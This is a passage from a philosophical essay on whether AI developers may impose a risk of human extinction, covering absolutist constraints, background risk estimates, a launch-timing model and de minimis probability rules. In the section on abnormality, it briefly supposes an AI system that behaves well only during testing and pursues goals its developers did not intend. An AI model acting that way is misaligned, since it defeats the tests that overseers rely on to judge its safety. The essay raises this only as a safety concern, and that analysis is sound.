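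Many philosophers who believe in moral constraints would say that recklessly endangering someone may violate that person's rights even if no harm results. On this view, a company that took an unjustified chance of extinction would have wronged billions of people even if its system turned out to be safe.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, offers absolutists a way to explain such wrongs without multiplying probabilities by values. In his example, a driver can save several days by crossing farmland where children often play, in a truck so high that he would not see them. He may not cross to sell his wheat. Tenenbaum assumes that during the school holidays, when more children are about, the driver may not cross even to bring food to a famine. But during the harvest, when a strictly enforced rule keeps children off the land, he should take the food across. The driver never intends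 to hit a child, so intention cannot explain the difference.

Tenenbaum argues that moral rules apply to intentional acts, and that a change in the risk can change which act a person is performing. Driving through a field where children may be playing is a different act from driving through one that is almost certainly empty. This fits how people ordinarily talk about endangering others. But an absolutist who used this argument against AI developers would still have to say how likely extinction must be before developing a system becomes an act of endangering humanity, and the answer looks very much like a threshold.

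The charge of recklessness is strongest when the agent has a safe alternative, as Jill does. If drug A did not exist and the patient were dying, giving him B or C could be right. Developers who say that humanity is also in danger without advanced AI are claiming that they too lack a safe alternative. Whether they do depends on what would happen if they stopped.

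## Is there any choice that carries no risk of extinction?

Jill could give her patient a drug that was certain not to kill him. Defenders of AI development often reply that humanity has no such option, because extinction is possible whatever anyone does. In Häggström's example, a pedestrian has a minute chance of starting a global catastrophe just by crossing a street. Decker writes in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post in favour of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), that someone who plays outside might catch a disease that wipes out humanity.

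Even staying in bed carries some chance of leading to human extinction, so a rule against every such chance would forbid everything a person can do. Anyone who holds that no risk of extinction is acceptable therefore has to explain which risks they mean.

The chances in these examples are extremely small, however. Suppose that all eight billion people perform a hundred acts a day, each with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of causing extinction. Together, these acts would create a chance of about 3 in 10 quadrillion a year. Even if each act were ten billion times more dangerous, the yearly chance would be only about 3 in a million. The argument refutes a ban on any chance at all, but it does little to show whether a 1% chance is acceptable.

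Decker thinks that people who drive to work can hardly object to AGI on the ground that it might kill others, and that they become consequentialists once they start arguing about which risk estimates to believe. Neither claim follows. People can accept a small risk and reject a larger one, as they do when they support a speed limit that allows 30 miles per hour and forbids 100, and they don't have to be consequentialists to support it.

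### Imposing a risk and allowing one

An absolutist can answer that the ban covers only risks that people impose, not risks they allow. Doing nothing would then always be a permissible option.

This reply relies on the constraint against doing harm. Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, defines it as the view that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argue in *The Paralysis Argument* (2021) that this constraint has an absurd consequence. Suppose a woman drives to a shop and slightly delays other drivers, some of whom conceive different children as a result. Those children's descendants will include murderers and possibly someone who starts a war that ends humanity, but also people who prevent murders and wars. Mogensen and MacAskill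 say, in a passage quoted in *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), that she has no more reason to expect good indirect effects than bad ones. But if harms she causes count for more than benefits she brings about, the bad effects should decide the matter, and she should stay at home and do as little as possible for the rest of her life.

Absolutists about extinction are in a worse position than the people Mogensen and MacAskill had in mind. Under Unruh's definition, a large enough benefit could still outweigh a harm, whereas an absolute ban allows no weighing. If the ban covered only imposed risks, one option would therefore be permissible, but nobody could live by it.

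One response is that people are not responsible for effects that come about through other people's choices. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument, Mogensen and MacAskill considered several objections of this kind and concluded that they all fail. The idea is somewhat plausible for extinction, since a pedestrian can set off a nuclear war only if someone else has built the weapons and decides to use them. But it would excuse too much, including a company that sold a program for designing viruses to anyone who asked, on the grounds that only its customers would ever release one.

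*Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and Altruistic Longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who accept the constraint are committed to paralysis only if they are also committed to thinking it wrong to have children. Most of them reject that view, so they can reject paralysis on similar grounds. The post also points out that, by Mogensen and MacAskill's reasoning, almost any act that makes a long human future more likely, such as deflecting an asteroid, is impermissible because a longer future contains more harms. Nobody who became an absolutist to protect humanity can accept a constraint with that result.

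The distinction between imposing a risk and allowing one works better for AI than for everyday life. An AI company that closes its research programme imposes no more risk than a pedestrian does, even if humanity later dies in a pandemic that its systems might have prevented. The distinction is less helpful to a government that already has nuclear weapons. Keeping them imposes some chance of extinction, but dismantling them is also an act, and it might tempt a rival to attack, so an absolutist can only advise the government to choose the smaller risk.

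### Chances with a known mechanism

An absolutist could instead forbid only chances that arise through an identifiable mechanism, much as Jonas limited his rule to well-grounded dangers. In *Great Uncertainty*, an essay on nanotechnology, Hansson (2004) uses the term "mere possibility argument" for reasoning that draws a conclusion just from the fact that something may happen. In his example, a smoker who hears that cigarettes can kill him answers that eggs, meat and milk can too, and that he can't give up everything. This is a bad answer because doctors know how smoking kills and have seen it happen many times. Nobody has comparable evidence against crossing a street.

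The restriction exempts the pedestrian, but many other ordinary acts still fall under the ban. People know how infections spread, so a man who boards a plane with a cough has an identifiable way of contributing to a pandemic. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports in *Extinction of the human species* that experts consider a natural pandemic very unlikely to be the primary cause of extinction, but he thinks one could plausibly contribute to it along with other disasters. The passenger's chance of helping to end humanity is therefore tiny but above zero.

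Particle physics is a harder case. Some physicists asked whether the RHIC collider in the United States might create a black hole, or strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter on contact. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports published estimates of the risk from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, or between 160 and 80,000 expected deaths among people now alive. He also cites the astronomer Martin Rees's view that the risk is zero on the most favoured theories. Cosmic rays often collide at much higher energies without causing a catastrophe. The physicists could describe a mechanism, but they had no evidence that it was real. An absolutist who treats any describable mechanism as a risk must ban the collider. Requiring evidence would allow the collider, but it would also allow a new technology whose dangers nobody has studied yet.

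The obvious excuse for the airline passenger is that his chance of causing extinction is too small to count, or de minimis. An absolutist who allows de minimis risks already holds a threshold view with a very low threshold.

### How large is the background risk?

Refraining from a risky act may not be safe, even if it is innocent. Its safety depends on the background risk, which is the chance of extinction that humanity faces whether or not anyone does the act.

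Part of this risk comes from nature. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how large that part could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. If extinction has a constant yearly rate μ, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about one in ten, so the true rate is probably below that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, they found that the rate is probably below 1 in 870,000 per year, or about 0.01% per century.

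Only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result. If a species needs a very long time to develop science, every species that asks the question will have a long record of survival, even if it survived by luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this with four models of how a species becomes able to study its own past. In the model where this takes a single chance event, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bounds. This is because, if the yearly risk were high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would mostly have done so unusually early, and so would have short records. The bound fails only if development takes a nearly fixed time, close to the whole 200,000 years, which the three authors find implausible.

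The bound also depends on the assumption that nature is no more dangerous to people now than it was to their ancestors. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a warning from the risk researcher Seth Baum that modern civilisation has its own vulnerabilities to natural disasters. A volcanic eruption that hunter-gatherers would have survived might destroy the food and power supplies that cities depend on.

No such record exists for dangers that people have created. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and a 2008 survey of experts put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19%. The Forecasting Research Institute collected more estimates in a 2022 tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the participants were experts on the various dangers and "superforecasters", who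 have a record of accurate predictions over short periods. Williams, who wrote up the results on biological risk with the institute, gives the estimates for pathogens, and Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives those for AI.

| Danger | Ord, existential catastrophe within a century | Specialists in the tournament, extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
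|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Pathogens | 3.3% | 1.01% | 0.012% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

These numbers have a weak basis. The estimates for pathogens differ by a factor of nearly 300, and the specialists' figure comes from only seven people. Williams says the institute recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so those experts may be more worried than their colleagues. Superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on questions that resolve quickly, and nobody knows whether their skill carries over to forecasts about 2100. The tournament also counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, although the survivors might have descendants. Ord intended only to give the right order of magnitude.

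The physical evidence is also largely inconclusive. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one team that estimates a nuclear war between Russia and the United States would kill over five billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocks the sunlight, and another team that expects much less smoke. He thinks such a war would be unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave survivors less able to deal with other threats. He is more optimistic than Schell, but Schell's argument requires only that extinction be possible.

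### Could AI make humanity safer?

If humanity is in danger anyway, a risky technology might reduce the total risk. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI because many other things threaten humanity and AI might save us from them. Five of the speakers whose public arguments appear in *Why They Disagree* (2025) similarly say that AI could solve problems beyond human ability, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom also denies that the alternative to AI is a "risk-free baseline".

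The background risk in this argument has to exclude AI. More than half of Ord's one in six comes from AI, and including it would treat the danger of AI as a reason to build AI. If the dangers are independent, removing Ord's 10% for AI leaves a risk of about 7.4% per century. Accepting Aaronson's 2% would then lower the total risk if AI removed slightly more than a quarter of the other dangers. By the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear war and pathogens together pose a risk of less than 0.1% by 2100, so a 2% risk would be more than twenty times as large as the dangers AI was supposed to remove.

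In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that stagnation is not perfectly safe if a risky technology already exists, although economists often treat it that way. Further development can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety. In a passage quoted in 2PM's commentary *Strategy* (2026), the two economists acknowledge that permanent stagnation can avoid the risks of advanced experiments altogether, and that if experimenting faster makes each experiment more dangerous, there is a limit to how fast growth should be. Their argument supports technological progress in general, so a government that accepted it could choose to fund vaccines, for example.

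### The best time to launch

Background risk recurs every year, while the risk from introducing a powerful AI system may be a transition risk, which people run only once. In 2021 Binder published a simple model of the trade-off between them.

Suppose humanity faces a yearly background risk *h* until someone launches an advanced AI system. If the launch happens after *t* years, it causes extinction with probability *p*(*t*), which falls as safety research improves. If the launch goes well, the system ends the background risk for good. The probability that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

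*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

To find the best launch date, differentiate this with respect to *t*:

*S*′(*t*) = e^(−*ht*) × [−*p*′(*t*) − *h*(1 − *p*(*t*))].

The exponential is never zero, so at the best date

−*p*′(*t*) = *h* × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

It is better to wait as long as waiting reduces the AI risk (the left side) faster than it lowers humanity's chance of reaching a successful launch (the right side).

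In an invented example, the background risk is 0.1% a year, and the AI risk starts at 10% and falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year. Then −*p*′ is 0.1*p*, and the condition becomes 0.1*p* = 0.001 × (1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.99%. The AI risk takes about 23 years to fall that far.

| Launch after | AI risk at launch | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10% | 90.0% |
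| 10 years | 3.7% | 95.4% |
| 23 years | 1.0% | 96.7% |
| 50 years | 0.07% | 95.1% |
| 100 years | 0.0005% | 90.5% |

Most of the danger on the best schedule comes from the 23 years of waiting (about 2.3%) and not from the launch.

Survival is the only benefit in the model, so on these numbers someone who gives survival strict lexical priority must support a launch that carries a 1% chance of extinction. An absolutist would still reject the launch, as they would the pandemic-preventing technology in the earlier case.

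Some of the model's results are hard to believe. If safety research never made AI safer and the background risk never fell, the best policy would be to launch immediately, even at a 99% risk, because extinction would eventually be certain without AI. This result depends on the background risk staying constant forever. In the earlier example, where the risk started at 10% per century and halved every century, humanity had about an 81% chance of surviving indefinitely without AI, so an immediate launch would improve its chances only if the AI risk were below 19%.

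Binder also noticed that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. If it thinks an enemy has a 1% chance of destroying it each year, and uses that figure in the formula instead of 0.1%, it will launch within a year, at an AI risk of about 9%. Everyone else would bear that risk too, including people in countries under no threat.

### How much can delay achieve?

People often argue that humanity is in danger without AI, so it is better to launch now than never. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out the option of launching later. In the table's example, launching now does slightly worse than waiting a hundred years and much worse than waiting ten.

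Delay has limits, though. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), which builds on Binder's condition, cites an estimate by AI forecasters at the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers stopped. A one-year delay would lower the AI risk in the invented example only from 10% to about 9%. In Gan's own scenario, by contrast, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research before resuming development could cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%, with a delay of no more than a year. But that result assumes a rate of progress in safety research that, as Gan says, nobody has measured. He adds that pausing work on stronger systems does not remove the danger from those already in use.

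The developers' argument also depends on the background risk being large compared with the AI risk, and the published figures suggest the opposite. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation, and a figure of 20% from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a 10% chance of extinction equals about 105 years of background risk. Comparing Amodei's figure with the superforecasters' background risk would greatly exaggerate the difference, because the superforecasters are also much less worried about AI, so both numbers should come from the same people. By the superforecasters' estimates, AI is about four times as dangerous as nuclear war and pathogens combined, and by the specialists'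 estimates it is about twice as dangerous. By Ord's estimates, it is about a third more dangerous than everything else combined.

The model also assumes that a successful launch ends every other danger. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes how AI could instead increase them, by making warfare more destructive or more likely to escalate, and by advancing fields such as biology faster than governments can regulate them. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, treats extinction risk as a balance between dangerous capabilities and defences, and argues that competition rewards the capabilities more than the defences. If AI helps people design viruses before it helps them stop epidemics, the background risk will rise before it falls. In Binder's formula, a higher background risk is a reason to launch sooner. Developers could then raise the risk with one system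 and cite it as grounds for releasing the next, but this is a weak justification if they could have avoided raising it.

People can also reduce the background risk without advanced AI. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across, and that the estimated chance of one hitting the Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from over 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise. If measures like these halved the background risk in the invented example to 0.05% a year, the best time to launch AI would be after 30 years instead of 23, and the AI risk at launch would fall to about 0.5%. Humanity's overall chance of survival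 would rise from 96.7% to 98%. Anyone who defends risking extinction from AI to remove other dangers therefore has to compare AI with telescopes, vaccines and arms treaties, as well as with doing nothing.

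## May a very small probability of extinction be ignored?

People can accept a risk because its benefits justify it, or they can leave it out of the decision because it is too small to bother with. A risk small enough to leave out is called de minimis, after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Most people who drive to a nearby shop, for example, never ask whether they might kill someone on the way. If some chances of extinction are also de minimis, absolutists can let people cross the street, and nobody needs to find a benefit large enough to justify those chances.

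The older form of the rule treats a small enough probability as zero. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, trace it to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The other form gives small probabilities less than their full weight. In the version Beckstead and Thomas describe, unlikely extremes only break ties between options that are otherwise equally good.

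### Fanaticism

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* discusses someone choosing between two grocery shops. One is nearer and cheaper, but the road to it passes some diplomatic buildings, so driving there slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, which could wreck urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. Suppose this adds 10⁻¹⁵ to the probability of extinction, and extinction would mean the loss of 10¹⁶ lives. Choosing the nearer shop then adds an expected loss of ten lives, which easily outweighs the shorter drive and lower prices. Smith thinks the shopper may ignore this risk and choose by distance and price.

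Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of a vast gain or loss outweigh everything else. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives the example of a stranger who asks for a little money and promises to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion happy days in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promise is large enough, paying has a higher expected value than refusing.

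A common defence of expected value is that following it gives the best results in the long run. Kosonen answers with a story in which Satan offers humanity a coin toss every fifty years. Tails brings everyone on Earth fifty years of agony, while heads creates an unimaginable number of happy planets. The coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads, even in 20 million tosses. The prize is so large that expected value still favours accepting every time, but accepting all 20 million tosses would almost certainly lead to a billion years of agony. Extinction also weakens the long-run defence, since nobody would be left to benefit from better luck later.

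A de minimis rule is not always necessary, however. If 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction is already trivial in ordinary expected value terms. People need the rule if they think the stakes are vastly larger or infinite, or if they give survival lexical priority over everything else.

### Fifty thousand trades with the devil

Ignoring small probabilities also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9% chance of working. That seems an excellent trade, so the person accepts. The devil then keeps offering new tickets, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

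| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After 50,000 trades, the person predictably dies that night. Each trade looked like an improvement, but the last ticket looks much worse than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking such gambles must have one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a minute chance of a large enough one, which is fanaticism. A timid theory, such as a de minimis rule, refuses in at least one case to accept a lower probability of a larger prize, however much larger the prize and however small the drop in probability. The third kind of theory allows *A* to be better than *B*, and *B* better than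 *C*, without *A* being better than *C*.

The argument also works for losses. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, a 99.8% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse still, and so on. Anyone who would ignore a tiny chance of a vast loss must say that, at some step, making the loss ten times as large but 0.1 percentage points less likely does not make the prospect worse. Beckstead and Thomas find timidity about losses especially implausible.

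The dilemma is less pressing for extinction if the loss is finite. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, a series in which the loss grows tenfold at each step reaches extinction after 16 steps, when the probability is still above 98%. Even if the losses grew only slightly faster than the probabilities fell, the series would end at a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶. The series therefore gives no reason to worry about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of extinction.

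If the loss might be infinite, recklessness leads back to Schell's conclusion. Suppose that for any finite loss, a 10⁻³⁰ chance of some larger finite loss is worse than the certainty of the smaller one. An infinite loss is worse than either, so a 10⁻³⁰ chance of it is worse than any certain finite loss. Someone who sets no upper limit on how much finite losses can matter must therefore let any chance of an infinite loss, however small, outweigh every finite loss.

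### Paying twice for nothing

*Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) argues that people who treat small probabilities as zero are open to exploitation. A money pump is a series of choices that each look sensible to the person making them but together guarantee a loss. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes the simplest kind, in which someone prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. She starts with *A*, swaps it for *C*, swaps *C* for *B*, and then pays a small sum to get *A* back.

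People who discount small probabilities need not have circular preferences, but their view has the weakness of violating the independence axiom, so a possibility common to two options can change which one they prefer. Suppose a government ignores any chance of extinction below one in a million and refuses to run a larger one. It is considering a valuable experiment with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, which can take place only if a coin lands heads. The current plan is to cancel the experiment however the coin lands. Before the toss, the government would prefer to run the experiment if the coin lands heads, because the overall chance of extinction is only 0.75 in a million. Once the coin has landed heads, the chance is 1.5 in a million and the government would prefer to cancel.

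1. Before the toss, a plan to go ahead on heads carries a 0.75-in-a-million chance of extinction. The government ignores this chance and pays a fee to adopt the plan.
2. If the coin lands heads, the chance rises to 1.5 in a million. The government can no longer ignore it, and pays a second fee to cancel.
3. If the coin lands tails, there is no experiment and the first fee was wasted.

Either way, the government pays to end up where it started. It could avoid the second fee by sticking to its plan, but it would then run an experiment that its own rule forbids. If it foresees that it will cancel, it can refuse the first fee, but then it cannot carry out the plan that its rule ranks highest. Kosonen considers several ways to escape exploitation and concludes that violating independence still makes discounting less plausible.

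This objection seems less serious for a government than for a theory of perfect rationality. Governments tolerate many rules that a clever opponent could exploit, and few opponents could exploit this one. But in the example, the government can also bring a risk under its limit by deciding earlier, which is a serious fault in a safety rule.

### Where to draw the line

Any cut-off for ignoring a risk seems arbitrary. Some risk managers use a fixed figure, such as a one-in-a-million chance that a given person will die. Others base it on the background risk people already face. Neither method transfers well to extinction. A one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone now alive means 8,000 expected deaths. The natural extinction rate is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year, but a cut-off at that level would allow people to ignore about 92,000 expected deaths a year, and the existence of a natural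 risk is a poor reason to add to it.

A defender of a cut-off can reply that many useful limits, such as speed limits, are arbitrary within a range, and that people can choose a cut-off by asking which risks it would be absurd to worry about. Beckstead and Thomas mention the suggestion that the cut-off is vague. These replies help with choosing a figure, but the results near the cut-off are still strange. Suppose the figure is one in a million. One act has a 0.99-in-a-million chance of causing extinction, and another has a 1.01-in-a-million chance of killing one person. Someone who ignores the smaller probability must prefer the act that might kill everyone. Making the cut-off vague makes it less clear where this happens but doesn't prevent it.

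People can also divide a risk until each part is small enough to ignore. Suppose a laboratory stores two viruses, and each has a 0.75-in-a-million chance of escaping and causing extinction. If its safety report lists them separately, both fall below a cut-off of one in a million. If the report has a single entry for extinction, the probability is 1.5 in a million, which is too high to ignore. When described in enough detail, every possible outcome of every act has a probability below the cut-off, and a rule that ignored all of them would leave no outcomes to consider.

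The tie-breaking version avoids this. It ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a fixed amount of probability at each end. If the cut-off is one in a million and the laboratory's extinction risk is 1.5 in a million, it ignores one in a million and counts the remaining 0.5 in a million, whether the report lists the risk as one entry or two. People therefore can't hide a risk by splitting it up within a single decision, but they can still divide it among several decisions, so the agglomeration problem remains.

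### Choosing an option that is never better

Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that de minimis rules have no place in a theory of how people ought to decide. One of their objections is that such a rule can permit choosing an option that is never better than the alternative and could be worse. For example, two designs for a power station might cost the same and produce the same electricity, but under an extremely rare combination of faults, the second would cause extinction while the first would do no harm. Someone who ignores the rare faults would regard the designs as equally good and might choose the second.

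Smith offers two replies. One is to accept the result, because if the builder may ignore the faults, the builder may also treat the designs as equivalent. That is hard to believe when the safer design costs nothing extra. The other is to let the ignored possibilities break ties, so that the builder must choose the first design.

Tie-breaking works only when there is an exact tie. If the safer design cost one dollar more, someone using a one-in-a-million cut-off would choose the cheaper design, even if that design had a 0.9-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. Spending the extra dollar would have prevented 7,200 expected deaths. Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point about options that are almost, but not quite, better in every respect.

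Stefánsson and Lundgren also argue that a de minimis rule either tells people to ignore risks they should not ignore, including the certain death of a person, or cannot be used by people with ordinary limits on their time and information. For example, if a lottery is certain to kill one person in a million, each person's risk is only one in a million, so a rule applied to each person's risk could ignore a certain death. Extinction does not raise this problem, because it would kill everyone together, so each person's risk is as large as the total. But limited information is still a problem, because people must know that a risk's probability is below the cut-off before they can ignore it, and for a new technology they usually don't.

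### Risks that would need a special explanation

Smith proposes identifying negligible risks without using probabilities. The proposal draws on *Varieties of Risk*, in which Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) question whether the risk of an event depends only on its probability. On what Smith calls the normic account, a risk is small when the event would be abnormal, meaning that it would call for a special explanation given the available evidence. People would want to know how a short drive to the shops had led to nuclear war, but nobody needs to explain why one lottery ticket won and not another.

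Smith ranks possibilities by their abnormality, meaning how much explanation they would need. He allows people to ignore those above a chosen level and weigh the rest by probability in the usual way. He doesn't require this, so people may still consider every possibility.

Two cases with the same probability illustrate the difference. Suppose that crossing a street has a 10⁻³⁰ chance of leading to extinction, and that a machine draws one ticket at random from 10³⁰, one of which will make it destroy humanity. A cut-off based on probability treats the two alike. On Smith's account, a pedestrian may ignore the chance of ending the world, but nobody may ignore the fatal ticket, however many other tickets there are, because drawing it would be no more abnormal than drawing any other. This fits the common feeling that entering humanity in such a lottery would be outrageous. Running the machine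 isn't necessarily always wrong, but the risk has to count, and its weight depends on how bad extinction would be.

The normic account also deals with the case of the two viruses. The escape of one virus or the other is exactly as abnormal as the more easily explained of the two escapes. So if the laboratory must not ignore the possibility that one or the other escapes, there is at least one virus whose escape, considered alone, it must not ignore.

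Despite this advantage, Smith's normic account has trouble with risks that add up. Suppose a dangerous machine has twenty safeguards, all of which must hold to prevent a disaster. Engineers have tested each one carefully, so any failure would need a special explanation, but each still has an independent 5% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is about 64%. Yet under Smith's rule, the failure of at least one safeguard is no more normal than the most normal single failure, so the rule could allow the engineers to ignore a disaster that will probably happen. They could require a higher level of abnormality before ignoring a risk, but that looks like adjusting the rule to get the right answer. *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (Smith, 2026) argues that reinterpreting the theory can partly answer this objection. Until someone solves the problem completely, it would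 be unwise to apply the normic account to a system that depends on many safeguards.

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that the worst dangers are often the most abnormal. Their example is radon, a radioactive gas that building materials usually release in tiny amounts and very occasionally in dangerous ones. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Knowing that the average level is low does not mean that a high level in one building would need explaining. If inspectors had tested the materials and found them safe, a high level would need explaining, and people might then be entitled to ignore the possibility.

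### Would extinction from AI be abnormal?

Smith's reply about radon suggests how to treat a new AI system. Earlier systems did not end humanity, but that evidence is like a low average radon level and does not show that a more capable system is safe. Thorough tests of that system would be better evidence if they could detect the danger. However, a system that behaves well only during testing could pass them and still be dangerous.

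Whether extinction would need a special explanation also depends on why people expect it. The usual argument is that an AI system would pursue goals its developers did not intend. On this argument, extinction would be the normal result of building such a system with present methods, even if nothing malfunctioned, and survival would need explaining. Sceptics think that training usually produces roughly the intended behaviour and that people would notice and fix serious faults, so extinction would require a strange series of failures.

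On Smith's account, a developer can ignore the danger of extinction only if the evidence makes at least one step towards it sufficiently abnormal, rather than something to expect. A disaster can be abnormal even when people know how it could happen, as a fatal crash on a short drive is even though people know how brakes fail. A sceptic could reasonably say that the poorly understood steps from losing control of a system to human extinction would need more explanation than the loss of control itself. But a developer who publicly gives a 10% or 25% chance of catastrophe, and explains how it would come about, is in a weak position to claim that any step is sufficiently abnormal.

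### From one in 10³⁰ to one in ten

The arguments about probability cut-offs matter most for risks such as the collider's, which published estimates put between 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵. A cut-off of 1 in 100,000, which Beckstead and Thomas use as an illustration, would allow almost that whole range to be ignored, whereas a cut-off of one in a billion would allow none of it to be. A probability of 10⁻³⁰ is below any cut-off anyone is likely to use.

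Estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are far above these figures. A 1% risk is 1,000 times as large as 1 in 100,000, a 10% risk is 10,000 times as large, and even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is 380 times as large. Someone who ignores small probabilities can therefore still take the danger from AI seriously. *Summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* reports Kosonen's similar argument that discounting small probabilities protects people from cases like the stranger's promise without undermining longtermism, the view that what matters most morally is how the far future goes.

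A company might try to bring a 1% risk below the cut-off by dividing its project into 10,000 decisions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. If it may ignore each chance, it never has to consider the total risk of 1%. The cut-off therefore has to apply to the project as a whole, and a project with a 1% chance of causing extinction needs another justification.

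## If some risk is tolerable, how high can it be?

To justify a 1% chance of extinction, a project's developers would have to show that humanity gets enough in return. Several researchers have tried to calculate how much risk a given benefit would justify. For AI, the published limits on acceptable risk range from less than 0.01% to 97%. Most of the disagreement is about which benefits count and whose lives matter, and very little is about how dangerous AI is.

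### Counting expected deaths

The simplest method compares the deaths an act is expected to cause with the deaths it would prevent. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive, so an act that carries this risk would have to save 8,000 lives to offset them. More generally, the highest acceptable probability is roughly the number of lives the act would save divided by the number it puts at risk.

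If an AI system would discover drugs that save a million people, the limit is 1 in 8,000, or about 0.01%. A larger benefit raises the limit. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year. A system that prevented every death for a year could therefore justify a risk of almost 0.8%.

These limits become far stricter if future people count. With 10¹⁶ future people at stake, a one-in-a-million risk means 10 billion expected deaths, so even saving everyone on Earth would not justify it. The limit for the drug-discovery system falls to 1 in 10 billion.

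The method gives no weight to wealth, and it treats the deaths of a child and a 90-year-old as equal losses. Economists have tried to include wealth, and Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths.

### Growth against extinction

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much extinction risk faster economic growth could justify. He imagines a planner who wants the best for everyone and decides how long to run an AI system that speeds up growth but might cause extinction in any year.

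The highest tolerable risk depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1 (logarithmic utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

An example with round numbers shows how the model works. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, consumption stays constant once the planner switches AI off, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of extinction. Suppose also that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. (A society that will pay $10 million to save someone with 40 years left is paying $250,000 per year of life, which is about six times an annual consumption of $40,000.)

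Running AI for one more year raises all later consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of human extinction. At first this risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the extra year is worth it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 1% risk is then as bad as losing 10% of consumption.

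Let *c* be consumption as a multiple of today's. With a coefficient of 1, a year of life is worth 6 + ln *c* times a year's consumption, which reaches ten when *c* is about 55. With a coefficient of 2, it is worth 7*c* − 1 times a year's consumption, which reaches ten when *c* is about 1.57.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
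| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

The first row matches Jones's result for logarithmic utility, where large gains in consumption can be worth a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. He also finds that the planner becomes far more cautious when the coefficient is 2 or more.

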